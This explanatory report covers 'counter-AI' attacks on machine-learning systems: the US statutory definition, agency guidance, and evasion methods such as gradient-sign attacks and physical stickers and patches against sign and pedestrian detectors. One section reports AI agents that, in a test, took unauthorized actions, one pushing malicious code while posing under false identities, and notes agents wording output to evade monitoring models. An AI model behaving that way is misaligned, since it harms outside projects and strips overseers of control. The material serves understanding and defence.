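# Counter-AI: deliberate manipulation of machine-learning systems and the guidance written to defend against it

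## How machine-learning systems work and where an attacker can reach them

Counter-AI is the US government's name for techniques for extracting information about an artificial-intelligence (AI) system, or learning how to manipulate it, in order to subvert it. A 2024 statute put the term into US law and ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance for defenders. Academic researchers study much the same attacks under the name adversarial machine learning. An attacker might put a sticker on a road to make a self-driving car swerve, or a rival might copy a commercial model by sending it thousands of ordinary-looking queries. Such attacks also matter to armed forces, which use AI to sort surveillance pictures and spot intruders on their networks.

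Most of these attacks exploit the way machine-learning systems are built. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software themselves, but a training program derives a machine-learning system's rules from examples. The resulting system tends to work well on inputs that resemble the examples and unpredictably on others. An attacker can therefore tamper with the examples or look for inputs that they didn't cover.

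### Training, inference and the decision boundary

A classifier is a program that assigns labels, such as "car", "truck" or "tank" for vehicles in photographs. A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. A small one, 224 pixels on each side with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier combines these with a second set of numbers, its parameters, and returns a score for each label, such as 0.90 for truck, 0.07 for car and 0.03 for tank. The parameters and the arithmetic that uses them make up the model. Lohn (2020) writes in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a model can have anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions. For his readers, he writes, the one principle that matters is that a model's accuracy depends on how well its parameters are tuned.

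Training does the tuning. The training program starts from random parameters, runs the model on a photograph that a person has already labelled, and measures the error with a formula, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. If a picture of a truck scores 0.2 for "truck", the loss is about 1.61; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The program then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

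new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient)

The program repeats this over thousands or millions of photographs. It cannot distinguish the patterns its owners want from those they don't. If every tank in the photographs is on snow, the program may learn to treat snow as evidence of a tank.

Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs. The parameters usually stay fixed at this stage, but Lohn points out that some systems keep training after deployment, so their training remains open to tampering for as long as they run. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work the same way, with text instead of pixels. They score the possible next fragments of text and build an answer one fragment at a time.

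Somewhere among all possible photographs lie those on which "car" and "truck" score exactly equal. They form the decision boundary: on one side of it the model answers "car", on the other "truck". The idea is easier to see with two numbers than with 150,528. Suppose that software first reduces each photograph to the vehicle's length and height in metres, and that the model computes

score = length + 2 × height − 9

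and answers "truck" whenever the score is above zero. A saloon car 4.5 metres long and 1.5 high scores −1.5. A lorry 7 metres long and 3 high scores 4. The boundary is the straight line on which length plus twice the height equals 9, and a van 5 metres long and 2.1 high falls just on the truck side of it, at 0.2.

An attacker who wants the van to pass for a car can use the same gradient method that trains the model, but take the gradient with respect to the input instead of the parameters. The gradient is 1 for length and 2 for height, so reducing the apparent height by 10 centimetres brings the van to the boundary, while reducing the apparent length would take 20. A real image model has a far more irregular boundary in far more dimensions, but the calculation is of the same kind, and any computer that can train the model can perform it. Lohn describes even the best-trained models as having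 a seemingly infinite supply of such imperfections, and adds that their owners often cannot patch them as they would patch ordinary software. A great many parameters jointly put the boundary in a slightly wrong place, so there is no single faulty line of code to replace.

### The points of contact

A deployed model is one part of a larger system. People or machines collect data, store it and train a model on it. Sensors then feed the finished model, or several models, and a person may review the output before it is used. An attacker can target any of these stages. Someone can reach the training stage without touching the developers' computers by posting pictures on a website from which the developers gather training data, or by publishing a ready-made model that they download as a starting point. Once the vehicle classifier is flying on a drone, whoever owns the vehicles below can change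 part of its input by repainting them.

Attackers can also reach many commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to a model on the provider's machines and receive the outputs. The customer never sees the model's parameters, but each output reveals a little about where the decision boundary lies, and an attacker can send a great many inputs.

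Lohn stresses that an attacker can corrupt training data or craft misleading inputs without breaking into the system, which leaves firewalls and access logs with less to catch. Conventional hacking still helps, since an intruder on the developer's network can alter the data or steal the model. The system around the model offers some protection. If a car's camera misidentifies a doctored stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the car may still brake because its radar has detected crossing traffic. Showing that a model can be fooled is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can defeat the whole system.

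Computer-security specialists classify the harm an attack can do by three properties that a system should keep, and Lohn applies them to machine learning.

*Confidentiality* means that information stays with those entitled to it. For example, a company might sell medical diagnoses from a model trained on patients' records. Deleting the records after training may not keep them confidential, because the model retains information about the patients and an outsider may be able to extract some of it with well-chosen questions.

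*Integrity* means that data and outputs remain correct. In 2019 the Chinese technology company Tencent showed that it could make a moving Tesla veer by attacking one of its machine-learning components.

*Availability* means the system works when its users need it. An attacker might feed the vehicle classifier images that take so long to process that the convoy has left before the label arrives. Lohn found in 2020 that attacks on availability had drawn the least interest of the three types.

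### What the attacker knows

Nobody can judge whether a system is secure without first specifying the attacker. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, can do, and knows. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (2023), a federally funded research centre, teaches that any test of a defence should begin by defining these three things. For the drone, the threat model might be that the enemy wants trucks to pass for cars, can paint the trucks but cannot touch the training data, and does not know which model the drone carries. If the enemy had a copy of the model, defending the same drone would be much harder.

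Specialists grade attackers by how much they know about the model. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a briefing from the Army Cyber Institute at the US Military Academy, distinguishes three levels of access and gives military examples of how an enemy might gain each.

With **white-box** access, the attacker has the model's internals, including its parameters and therefore its gradients. An enemy could gain this access by stealing the code, decompiling it (converting the finished program back into something readable), or finding out which open-source parts the developers used. If a military builds on a published model, an enemy can get part of the system's internals without stealing anything.

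With **black-box** access, the attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs but cannot inspect the system's internals. Bastian's examples are a captured, tamper-resistant device that still contains the analysis software and a remote system whose API permits repeated probing.

With **hidden-box** access, the attacker has no contact with the model and works from assumptions. An enemy might predict how American forces conduct surveillance, and from that guess what kind of AI they use for it.

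An attacker's level of access can change. Engineers who break the captured device's protection move from black-box to white-box access. An attacker who records enough answers from an API can train a close copy of the model, and Lohn notes that this makes the other kinds of attack easier.

It would be natural to suppose that an attacker confined to guesswork poses little danger. Bastian reported an experiment that tells against this. The experimenters took two face-matching networks of different design and trained them on separate portions of the same research collection of faces. One played the deployed system, the other a stand-in that the attacker had built. They used the stand-in to compute small alterations to photographs, then fed the altered photographs to the deployed network. Over 100,000 pairs of images its performance fell substantially, although the attack had made no use of its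 parameters or its answers. (Bastian called this a black-box attack, but since the attacker had no information about the deployed model it sits closer to his own definition of a hidden box. Usage in the field is loose on this point.)

The stand-in had advantages that a real enemy might lack. It performed exactly the same task as its target, and its training faces came from the same collection. Bastian thought an adversary might struggle to build a stand-in for an AI tool that helps officers follow propaganda and public sentiment, because so little of that system is visible from outside. For a network-monitoring tool, he saw the heavy processing of data before it reaches the model as an obstacle. Secrecy about a system therefore probably gives some protection, though how much depends on how easily an outsider can guess the task and find similar data.

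### Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing

The NSA has a short formula for all this. On the web page of its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, it defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Each verb corresponds to a family of attacks:

- Learning the wrong thing is the result of poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process.
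- Doing the wrong thing is the result of evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that a finished model errs.
- Revealing the wrong thing is the result of extraction, in which the attacker queries a model to obtain its parameters, its abilities or its training data.

The three verbs predate the NSA's current page. The Software Engineering Institute used the same scheme in a 2023 lesson and traced it to a 2021 white paper. Kegelmeyer (2023), in slides for a March talk on adversarial machine learning, used a close variant: subvert, evade, reveal. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads, fits less neatly because it makes the model do the wrong thing, which is often to reveal something. The formula also has no verb for a system that stops working, although the NSA lists availability beside confidentiality and integrity in the same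 answer on its page. The agency treats AI security as an extension of ordinary secure software development that must cover training data, training software and the model's abilities as well as the code.

### The agencies and their new names

Three US agencies write most of the federal guidance in this field. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War (until 2025 the Department of Defense), gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps protect military and classified systems and their suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards, including some for AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their computer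 systems.

Several offices changed their names in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their communications and other non-statutory documents. *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, in Hindustan Times, includes the order's full text, which gives the new term the same scope as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and leaves older documents unchanged. Confusingly, researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities.

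AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) reported the founding of the NSA's centre, which the agency called the AI Security Center until the order. The Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced models, part of NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with what FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described as more or less the same role, including guidance on the security of AI systems. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, and its programmes continue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Statutes keep the old wording until Congress amends them, so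 the 2024 law on counter-AI still uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout.

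## What "counter-AI" means and where its edges are

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, part of the US Intelligence Authorization Act that passed with that year's defence bill, defines counter-artificial intelligence as "techniques or procedures" that either "extract information about the behavior or characteristics of an artificial intelligence system" or serve "to learn how to manipulate" one. They count only if their purpose is "to subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system "or adjacent system".

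The definition applies only within its own section, where it determines which attacks the NSA's centre must write guidance against. It does not create a crime. Its limits matter mainly to the people who write and follow the guidance, because a threat outside the definition may be another office's responsibility or no office's.

### The definition phrase by phrase

An outsider can **extract information** about a system's behaviour just by using it and recording the results, for example by sending the vehicle classifier a few thousand photographs and noting the labels. "Characteristics" covers the parameters and the design, and probably the training data too, though that is arguable. A patient's record that a medical model has memorised is information *in* the system, and a strict reader might deny that it is *about* the system. But leaking such records is an obvious loss of confidentiality,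 which the same sentence lists as one of the harms, so the wider reading seems better.

Taken literally, "learn how to manipulate" covers studying how to manipulate a system but not actually manipulating it. It would include an engineer who computes a pattern that makes a classifier mistake a lorry for a car, but not the soldier who paints that pattern on the lorry. Congress almost certainly meant to include the soldier, since guidance that ignored the painted lorry would protect no one. The phrase does make clear that preparation counts, so an enemy who has spent a year probing a captured drone is already practising counter-AI, even without having fooled one in flight.

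The words "in order to subvert" make intent the main test of whether something is counter-AI. Suppose two people each send the same 10,000 altered photographs to a commercial image model. One works at a university and will report the mistakes to the model's maker, while the other works for an army whose enemy has bought the model. The provider's logs look the same in both cases, but only the second person is practising counter-AI, because only the second wants the model to fail when somebody depends on it.

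The definition depends entirely on purpose and doesn't mention authorization. An employee with every right to see a model's parameters is practising counter-AI if he studies them to help a foreign service defeat it. The definition applies regardless of whose system is the target, so it also covers American officers working out how to mislead an enemy's AI. Defenders can rarely observe purpose, so in practice they have to guard against the technique, whoever is using it.

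Congress did not define **adjacent system**. The phrase fits an attack that uses an AI system to reach another system. For example, an attacker might plant instructions in an email so that an AI assistant that reads it forwards files from a company's server. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, quotes a similar phrase from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry: "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system". That wording covers whatever the AI controls or produces. "Adjacent" is looser and might also include a camera that supplies the model's input.

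### Where the wording came from

The definition of counter-AI was probably adapted from NIST's wording. *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), defines adversarial machine learning as extracting information about the "behavior and characteristics of an ML system", or learning how to manipulate its inputs, or both, "in order to obtain a preferred outcome". The page is undated, but Swaney (2024) paraphrased very similar language from NIST in March 2024, six weeks before the definition of counter-AI appeared in a Senate bill. The borrowing is an inference from the close similarity in wording, but it would explain the odd phrase "learn how to manipulate".

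If the drafters did start from NIST's text, they made three important changes. They widened machine learning to AI. They dropped the reference to inputs, so the definition can also cover tampering with training data. They also replaced the "preferred outcome" with subversion. Someone who rewords a question until a chatbot gives a better answer fits NIST's definition, because they have learned how to manipulate the chatbot's inputs to obtain a preferred outcome, but not the statute's, because they haven't subverted anything.

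The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), introduced on 1 May 2024 by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, defines counter-AI word for word as the eventual law does. In the same bill, an "artificial intelligence security incident" involves a "third party", and a "vulnerability" is a weakness that a third party could exploit "without authorization". The drafters clearly had permission in mind but left it out of the definition of counter-AI, whether by choice or by oversight.

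The bill's sponsors used "counter-AI" inconsistently. In *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024), the Office of Senator Mark Warner used "adversarial machine learning" and "counter-AI" as two names for the same research, on exploits that subvert AI systems. The same announcement promised that the new NSA centre would "drive counter-AI research", which sounds more like defensive work.

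Congress enacted the definition and the centre in December 2024. Section 6504 omits the bill's neighbouring definitions, so readers of the statute can no longer see how the drafters worded definitions that they wanted to depend on permission. It also omits a test-bed that the bill would have opened to outside researchers.

Warner returned to the subject in July 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which repeats the definition exactly but, without explanation, changes the term to "adversarial-artificial intelligence". The new name is closer to the researchers' term, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a kind of defence. The bill would add a test-bed to section 6504 but leave the old definition there untouched, so if it passed, US law would have two names for the same thing. The bill also adds model theft and attacks on a model's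 safety mechanisms to the list of techniques that exploit vulnerabilities. It tightens the definition of a security incident, which now refers to "unauthorized extraction" by "an unauthorized party", but the renamed definition still does not mention permission.

### Other things people mean by it

Outside the statute, "counter-AI" has at least three other meanings, and some writers mix them.

In his 2022 Army briefing, Bastian called the attacks "adversarial AI" and mostly used "counter-AI" for the response to them, as in counter-AI assessments and a counter-AI tool. On one slide, he recommends building "counter-AI techniques" into a system's algorithms, whereas under the statute, counter-AI techniques are what the NSA must help people prevent. But he also used the term for attacks on a slide about software that analyses propaganda, where he lists ways an enemy could mislead the software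 by deleting letters and swapping words under the heading "Counter-AI Attacks". His references include a 2019 study with "Counter-AI" in its title, so the term was in use at least five years before Congress defined it.

An inquirer asked a Defense Department research service about industry's investment in products "in support of counter-artificial intelligence offensive tools and techniques". The phrase could mean offensive tools for use against AI, or ways of countering other people's offensive AI. Payne, Friar and Smedley (2024) took it the second way in *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques*. They concluded that defensive AI was the best way to counter offensive AI, and wrote mostly about AI-driven malware and about security products that learn what normal network traffic looks like. They mentioned poisoning and misleading inputs only in passing, so their answer was of little use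 if the inquirer wanted to know about tools for attacking an enemy's models.

Businesses also use the term in another sense. In *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*, an article from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, Sant-Miller applies "counter AI" and "counter SI" to planting false passwords and decoy files that mislead AI-driven hacking tools inside a network. This is defence in the everyday sense, but it also fits the statute, because the defender has learned how to manipulate an AI system to subvert its integrity, even though that system belongs to an attacker.

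Older labels were clearer than "counter-AI" about who is opposing whom, because they put "counter" in front of "adversarial". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kegelmeyer (2023) described work on "counter-adversarial data analytics" at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory. This work had drawn steady funding since 2013 and covered optimisation and statistical analysis as well as machine learning. His colleague Wendt, in *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, used "counter-adversarial machine learning" to mean the defence of machine-learning systems, and warned that the field's vocabulary was still changing.

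From here on, this report uses "counter-AI" to mean the attack, as the statute does, and "counter-AI defence" to mean protection against it. The statutory sense is the only one of these that binds an agency, and it determines what the NSA's guidance must cover. It is also precise enough to test on borderline cases. However, a military document with "counter-AI" in its title may well be about defence, so readers will have to check which sense it uses.

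### Jamming, decoys and forgeries

The definition probably excludes an army dazzling a drone's camera with a laser. The laser deprives the classifier of pictures and so makes the system unavailable, which is one of the harms in the definition. But the army hasn't extracted anything from the AI or learned how to manipulate it, and the same laser would defeat a human watching the video feed. This kind of electronic warfare long predates machine learning.

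Suppose the army has studied the model and found a flicker of light that makes it label every lorry a car, while a person watching the feed sees only a faint shimmer. This is counter-AI, even though the equipment may be identical. As a rough test, a trick that would work just as well on a human looking at the same picture is not counter-AI.

A similar distinction applies to decoys. Bastian separated traditional countermeasures, such as camouflage and disguise, from those with similar aims engineered specifically to defeat AI. An inflatable tank built to deceive pilots is an ordinary decoy, even if it also fools a classifier. Builders who test forty paint schemes on a classifier and keep the one that scores highest for "tank" are practising counter-AI, even if the result looks the same, because they designed it to fool AI.

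Counter-AI doesn't require mathematics. Kegelmeyer warned that an attack on a machine-learning system might involve no adversarial machine learning, and gave the example of a 2020 performance by the artist Simon Weckert, who pulled a handcart of 99 smartphones through Berlin until Google Maps showed a traffic jam on an empty road. Weckert had learned how to manipulate the system by working out what it counted as traffic and feeding it a false version. Whether an artwork "subverts" anything is debatable, but an enemy who used the same method to divert a convoy would clearly meet the definition. In this respect, counter-AI is broader than the techniques that make up most of the research literature.

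In another respect counter-AI is narrower, because it covers only attacks that subvert an AI system. Both Sandia researchers also counted the hostile use of AI as a category of attack, with faked video and audio as the usual example. Kegelmeyer described malware on a hospital's network that adds an AI-generated tumour to a particular patient's lung scan. This is counter-AI if the hospital uses a model to read its scans and the attacker designed the tumour to fool it. It is not counter-AI if a doctor reads the scan, because the attack then deceives a person.

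### Stolen and copied models

An intruder who uses a stolen password to copy a file of model parameters has used only ordinary hacking. Kegelmeyer's programme would have left this case to others, because he worked on algorithmic vulnerabilities, which he distinguished from those in hardware and software. The statute does not make this distinction, and it covers the theft because copying the parameters extracts about the fullest possible information on a system's characteristics and subverts its confidentiality. Raunak and Cihon also list model theft as an attack on AI, alongside poisoning and prompt injection, and they add the compromise of the computers on which a model runs.

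Stealing a model from a server is both hacking and counter-AI, whereas stealing payroll data from the same server is only hacking. The overlap between the two categories causes few problems. The familiar defences against break-ins still apply, but stealing a model also gives the thief white-box access, which makes it possible to calculate attacks on every deployed copy.

Copying a model through its API is harder to classify, because the copier may be a customer in good standing. A firm that pays for access, sends a million questions and trains its own model on the answers hasn't broken into anything, and it can argue that the provider chose to show it every answer. The provider can reply that the answers together reveal what no single answer does, namely the abilities that it sells access to and keeps to itself. That reply seems stronger where the provider's terms forbid copying. Where they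 allow it, the provider isn't keeping the abilities confidential from that customer, so there is no confidentiality to subvert. Permission therefore still matters because the definition includes the word "confidentiality", although the drafters left permission itself out.

Officials have not agreed on what counts as counter-AI. Raunak and Cihon's scheme classifies model theft as an attack on AI, but training an uncensored model on another model's answers as misuse of AI. Warner's 2026 U.S. Senate bill may also leave a gap, because it requires both an unauthorized extraction and "an unauthorized party". A paying customer who breaks the terms of service carries out an unauthorized extraction but is arguably not an unauthorized party.

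### A safety researcher's probe

A tester whom the developer hires to fool the vehicle classifier temporarily subverts its integrity. The definition excludes this test only if "in order to" refers to the tester's final aim, which is to make the classifier harder to fool. That is the natural reading, and under any other the NSA's centre would have to write guidance against its own side's testing.

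Under the purpose test, a researcher who probes the model without permission and then reports the flaw to its maker also falls outside counter-AI, but a contractor with a valid login who secretly passes the flaw to an enemy does not. A test based on permission would reverse both results, which would be worse. Purpose is much harder to apply, though, because a provider can look up whether an account had permission but can only guess at what its owner wanted. The same code can also be used for different purposes. Once the researcher publishes her method, an enemy can use it for counter-AI, even though her own work was research.

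### Agents that misbehave unprompted

In all these cases, a person deliberately targets an AI system. No such person was behind a July 2026 incident at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute had given AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, a cybersecurity challenge and access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real projects and people, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the agents could do, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary products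 misbehave.

Nobody had manipulated these agents, so their conduct was not the result of counter-AI. Two months earlier, Raunak and Cihon had drawn this distinction between incidents in which AI is the "object" of an attack and those in which it is the "subject" that does the harm.

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices, based on that distinction, for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. Their central term is the "SI control incident", SI being the government's new abbreviation for AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the term covers significant "uninstructed" actions by agents that break the limits an operator has set on their task or that undermine human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.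 The National Law Review explains that when an agent acts on a prompt injection or a planted backdoor, the agencies therefore treat the action as instructed, because the attacker directed it.

The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Operators should give agents only the access a task needs, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should also plant canaries, which are lures that raise an alarm when an agent exceeds its limits. After an incident, operators should shut down the affected runs, preserve the model and its logs, and restart only after checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. They should report it to the people affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public. If the incident happened during training, they also have to recover without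 reinforcing the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the agencies' exclusion of injected and backdoored behaviour a blind spot. By his account, four leading AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized action by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party. For an affected company, such an incident is an intrusion regardless of what caused the agent to act.

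He is right that victims' first steps will be the same in either case, but the cause matters a lot to investigators. If someone injected instructions, there is an attacker to find and a channel to close; otherwise, the fault lies in the agent's training or in the limits around it. Investigators often won't know the cause at first. An agent that reads forty web pages and then sends a stranger a password may have followed a hidden line on one of them, and only a full record of what it read can show whether it did. Injected behaviour should eventually get separate guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part revision of its general incident response handbook, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

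The October practices also raise a borderline case. They advise operators to assume that an agent's output may contain exploits aimed at the software that monitors it, which is often a language model too. An agent that words its output to evade such a monitor is manipulating an AI system, and the effect is to subvert that system's integrity. The statute does not require the attacker to be human, but it does require a purpose, and Congress did not indicate whether a machine can have one.

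## Evasion: inputs altered to make a finished model err

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input and leaves the model itself unaltered. In the earlier example, taking 10 centimetres off the van's apparent height brought it to the decision boundary. Attackers of real models have to find such a change among thousands of input numbers instead of two. They also have to limit the change, because one that everyone notices, or that no printer can reproduce, may be useless.

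### Finding the worst small change

Let x be the original input, y its correct label and f(x) the label that the model returns. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the limit on it. Any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker needs a δ that produces a particular wrong label, y*, so that f(x + δ) = y*.

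Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an input in one of two ways. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker may shift every colour value in a photograph by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few numbers or a tiny change to many.

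Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to compute such a change, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the altered input, θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, and J is the loss, the measure of error used in training. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one slope for each input number. "Sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every number moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the model's error. Attackers then clip any value outside the valid range, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives as 0 to 255 for an ordinary image. In the van example, the method reduces apparent length and height together. With ε at 7 centimetres, the score falls from 0.2 to −0.01 and the model classifies the van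 as a car.

Seven centimetres is a fairly large change, because the van has only two numbers to alter. Take instead a model that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose the weights average 0.01 in absolute value. Changing one input by 0.01 moves the score by about 0.0001. Changing all of them by 0.01, each in its worst direction, moves the score by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

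which could easily change the label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is exactly 0.01 in size, they typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore cope well with a grainy camera and still fail against an attacker. And a photograph with 150,528 numbers offers the attacker fifteen times as many small pushes as this example.

Real networks fail in much the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues made GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, mislabel a photograph by shifting each colour value by about the smallest step an image file can store. On handwritten digits they used a much larger shift, a quarter of the range from black to white, which still left the digits readable. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

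They blamed the failures on networks behaving too much like the simple weighted sum above. That is probably only part of the explanation. Many networks are exactly linear only within small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that original images and their altered versions lay in different regions, and that the network's output bent more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. An attacker who computes the gradient only once, at the original image, is using directions that soon become inaccurate as the image changes.

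Projected gradient descent gets round this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)))

The input after k steps is xₖ, and α (alpha) is the step size, usually well below ε. The clipping, or projection, keeps every number within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with y* and subtracts the step instead of adding it. This attack became a standard benchmark for white-box tests (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*).

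### Attacks without the parameters

Both formulas use the target model's gradient, which an adversary can compute only with white-box access. Most adversaries lack that access, but they can either use the gradient of another model or estimate the gradient by querying the target.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a stand-in model for the same task, computes the change on it, and uses that change against the real target. This works because networks trained for similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes, as the Army's face-matching experiment also showed. The method needs no contact with the target, but it usually succeeds less often than an attack computed on the target itself. A network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misread 89.4% of digits when the changes were computed on that same network, and 40.9% when they were computed on a second one. Attackers can improve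 their odds by computing a change that fools several stand-ins, on the theory that it exploits something the target shares.

A query attack needs black-box access. If the model returns its scores, the attacker can slightly change one input number, see how the score changes, and so measure one component of the gradient. Doing this for every number in a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph takes 150,529 queries for a single step, including one for the unaltered picture. Practical attacks save queries by changing all the numbers at once in random patterns and averaging the results. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, stepping back whenever the right label returns.

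*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes both white-box and black-box attacks on robots. The white-box attacker uses the gradients of the robot's model, while the black-box attacker submits pictures and instructions and sees only the movements the model proposes. Queries are of little use when the attacker can't see the model's output, so someone trying to fool a passing drone or car will generally have to rely on transfer.

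### Stickers on stop signs

Attackers working outdoors can't adjust every pixel, but they can change a small area as much as they like, usually with a printed patch. The patch has to keep fooling the model as the camera moves.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, handled this by designing one set of stickers for many photographs at once. They searched for the δ that minimised

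average over i of J(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*) + λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS

Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign at a different distance, angle or brightness. M is a mask that confines the change to the stickers, and Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the picture. The term with λ (lambda) keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. An image classifier identified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs. Stickers shaped like graffiti worked in two-thirds of the positions. The researchers also filmed the first design from a car travelling at up to 20 mph, and the classifier misclassified the sign in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

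The set-up helped the attackers, who had white-box access to a classifier they had built themselves and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser, partly random cropping, the success rate averaged 70%. A car's software first has to find the sign, using a detector, a model that locates objects as well as naming them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that such attacks failed against standard detectors at the time. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car without access to its model.

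Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They rebuilt three published attacks, generated each using two stand-in models, and drove four recent cars from best-selling US brands towards the altered signs. They ran all the tests on sunny afternoons at 5 mph. Of 30 combinations of attack, stand-in model, car and sign, 28 failed every time. The other two succeeded on all three attempts, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

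One reason may be that some cars keep detected signs in memory. Three of the four, after detecting a sign for one second, still had it in memory a minute after the testers hid it, and dropped it only on passing the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign needs to be detected only once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the attacks fooled had it and the one car without it resisted all six attacks. Differences between the stand-in models and the cars' own probably matter at least as much.

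### Patches against detectors and robots

Patches that hide people from detectors can work well at close range. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test filmed from a car as it approached a pedestrian from 20 metres. The detector found the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when they held a blank sheet of A4 paper, but failed to detect them when the sheet carried the patch. The blank sheet served as a control, because any object held in front of someone hides part of them.

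The effect weakens with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 phone pictures of a printed patch. The detector's average precision, a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false alarms, rose from 60% at point-blank range to 85% at 9 metres. Yan and colleagues reported high success for a 24-centimetre patch worn on the body, but their measured tests stopped at 1.5 metres and 30 degrees to either side. They describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, which seems too short for a camera mounted on a pole. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes physical tests for often presenting isolated successes, which conceals how limited patches are.

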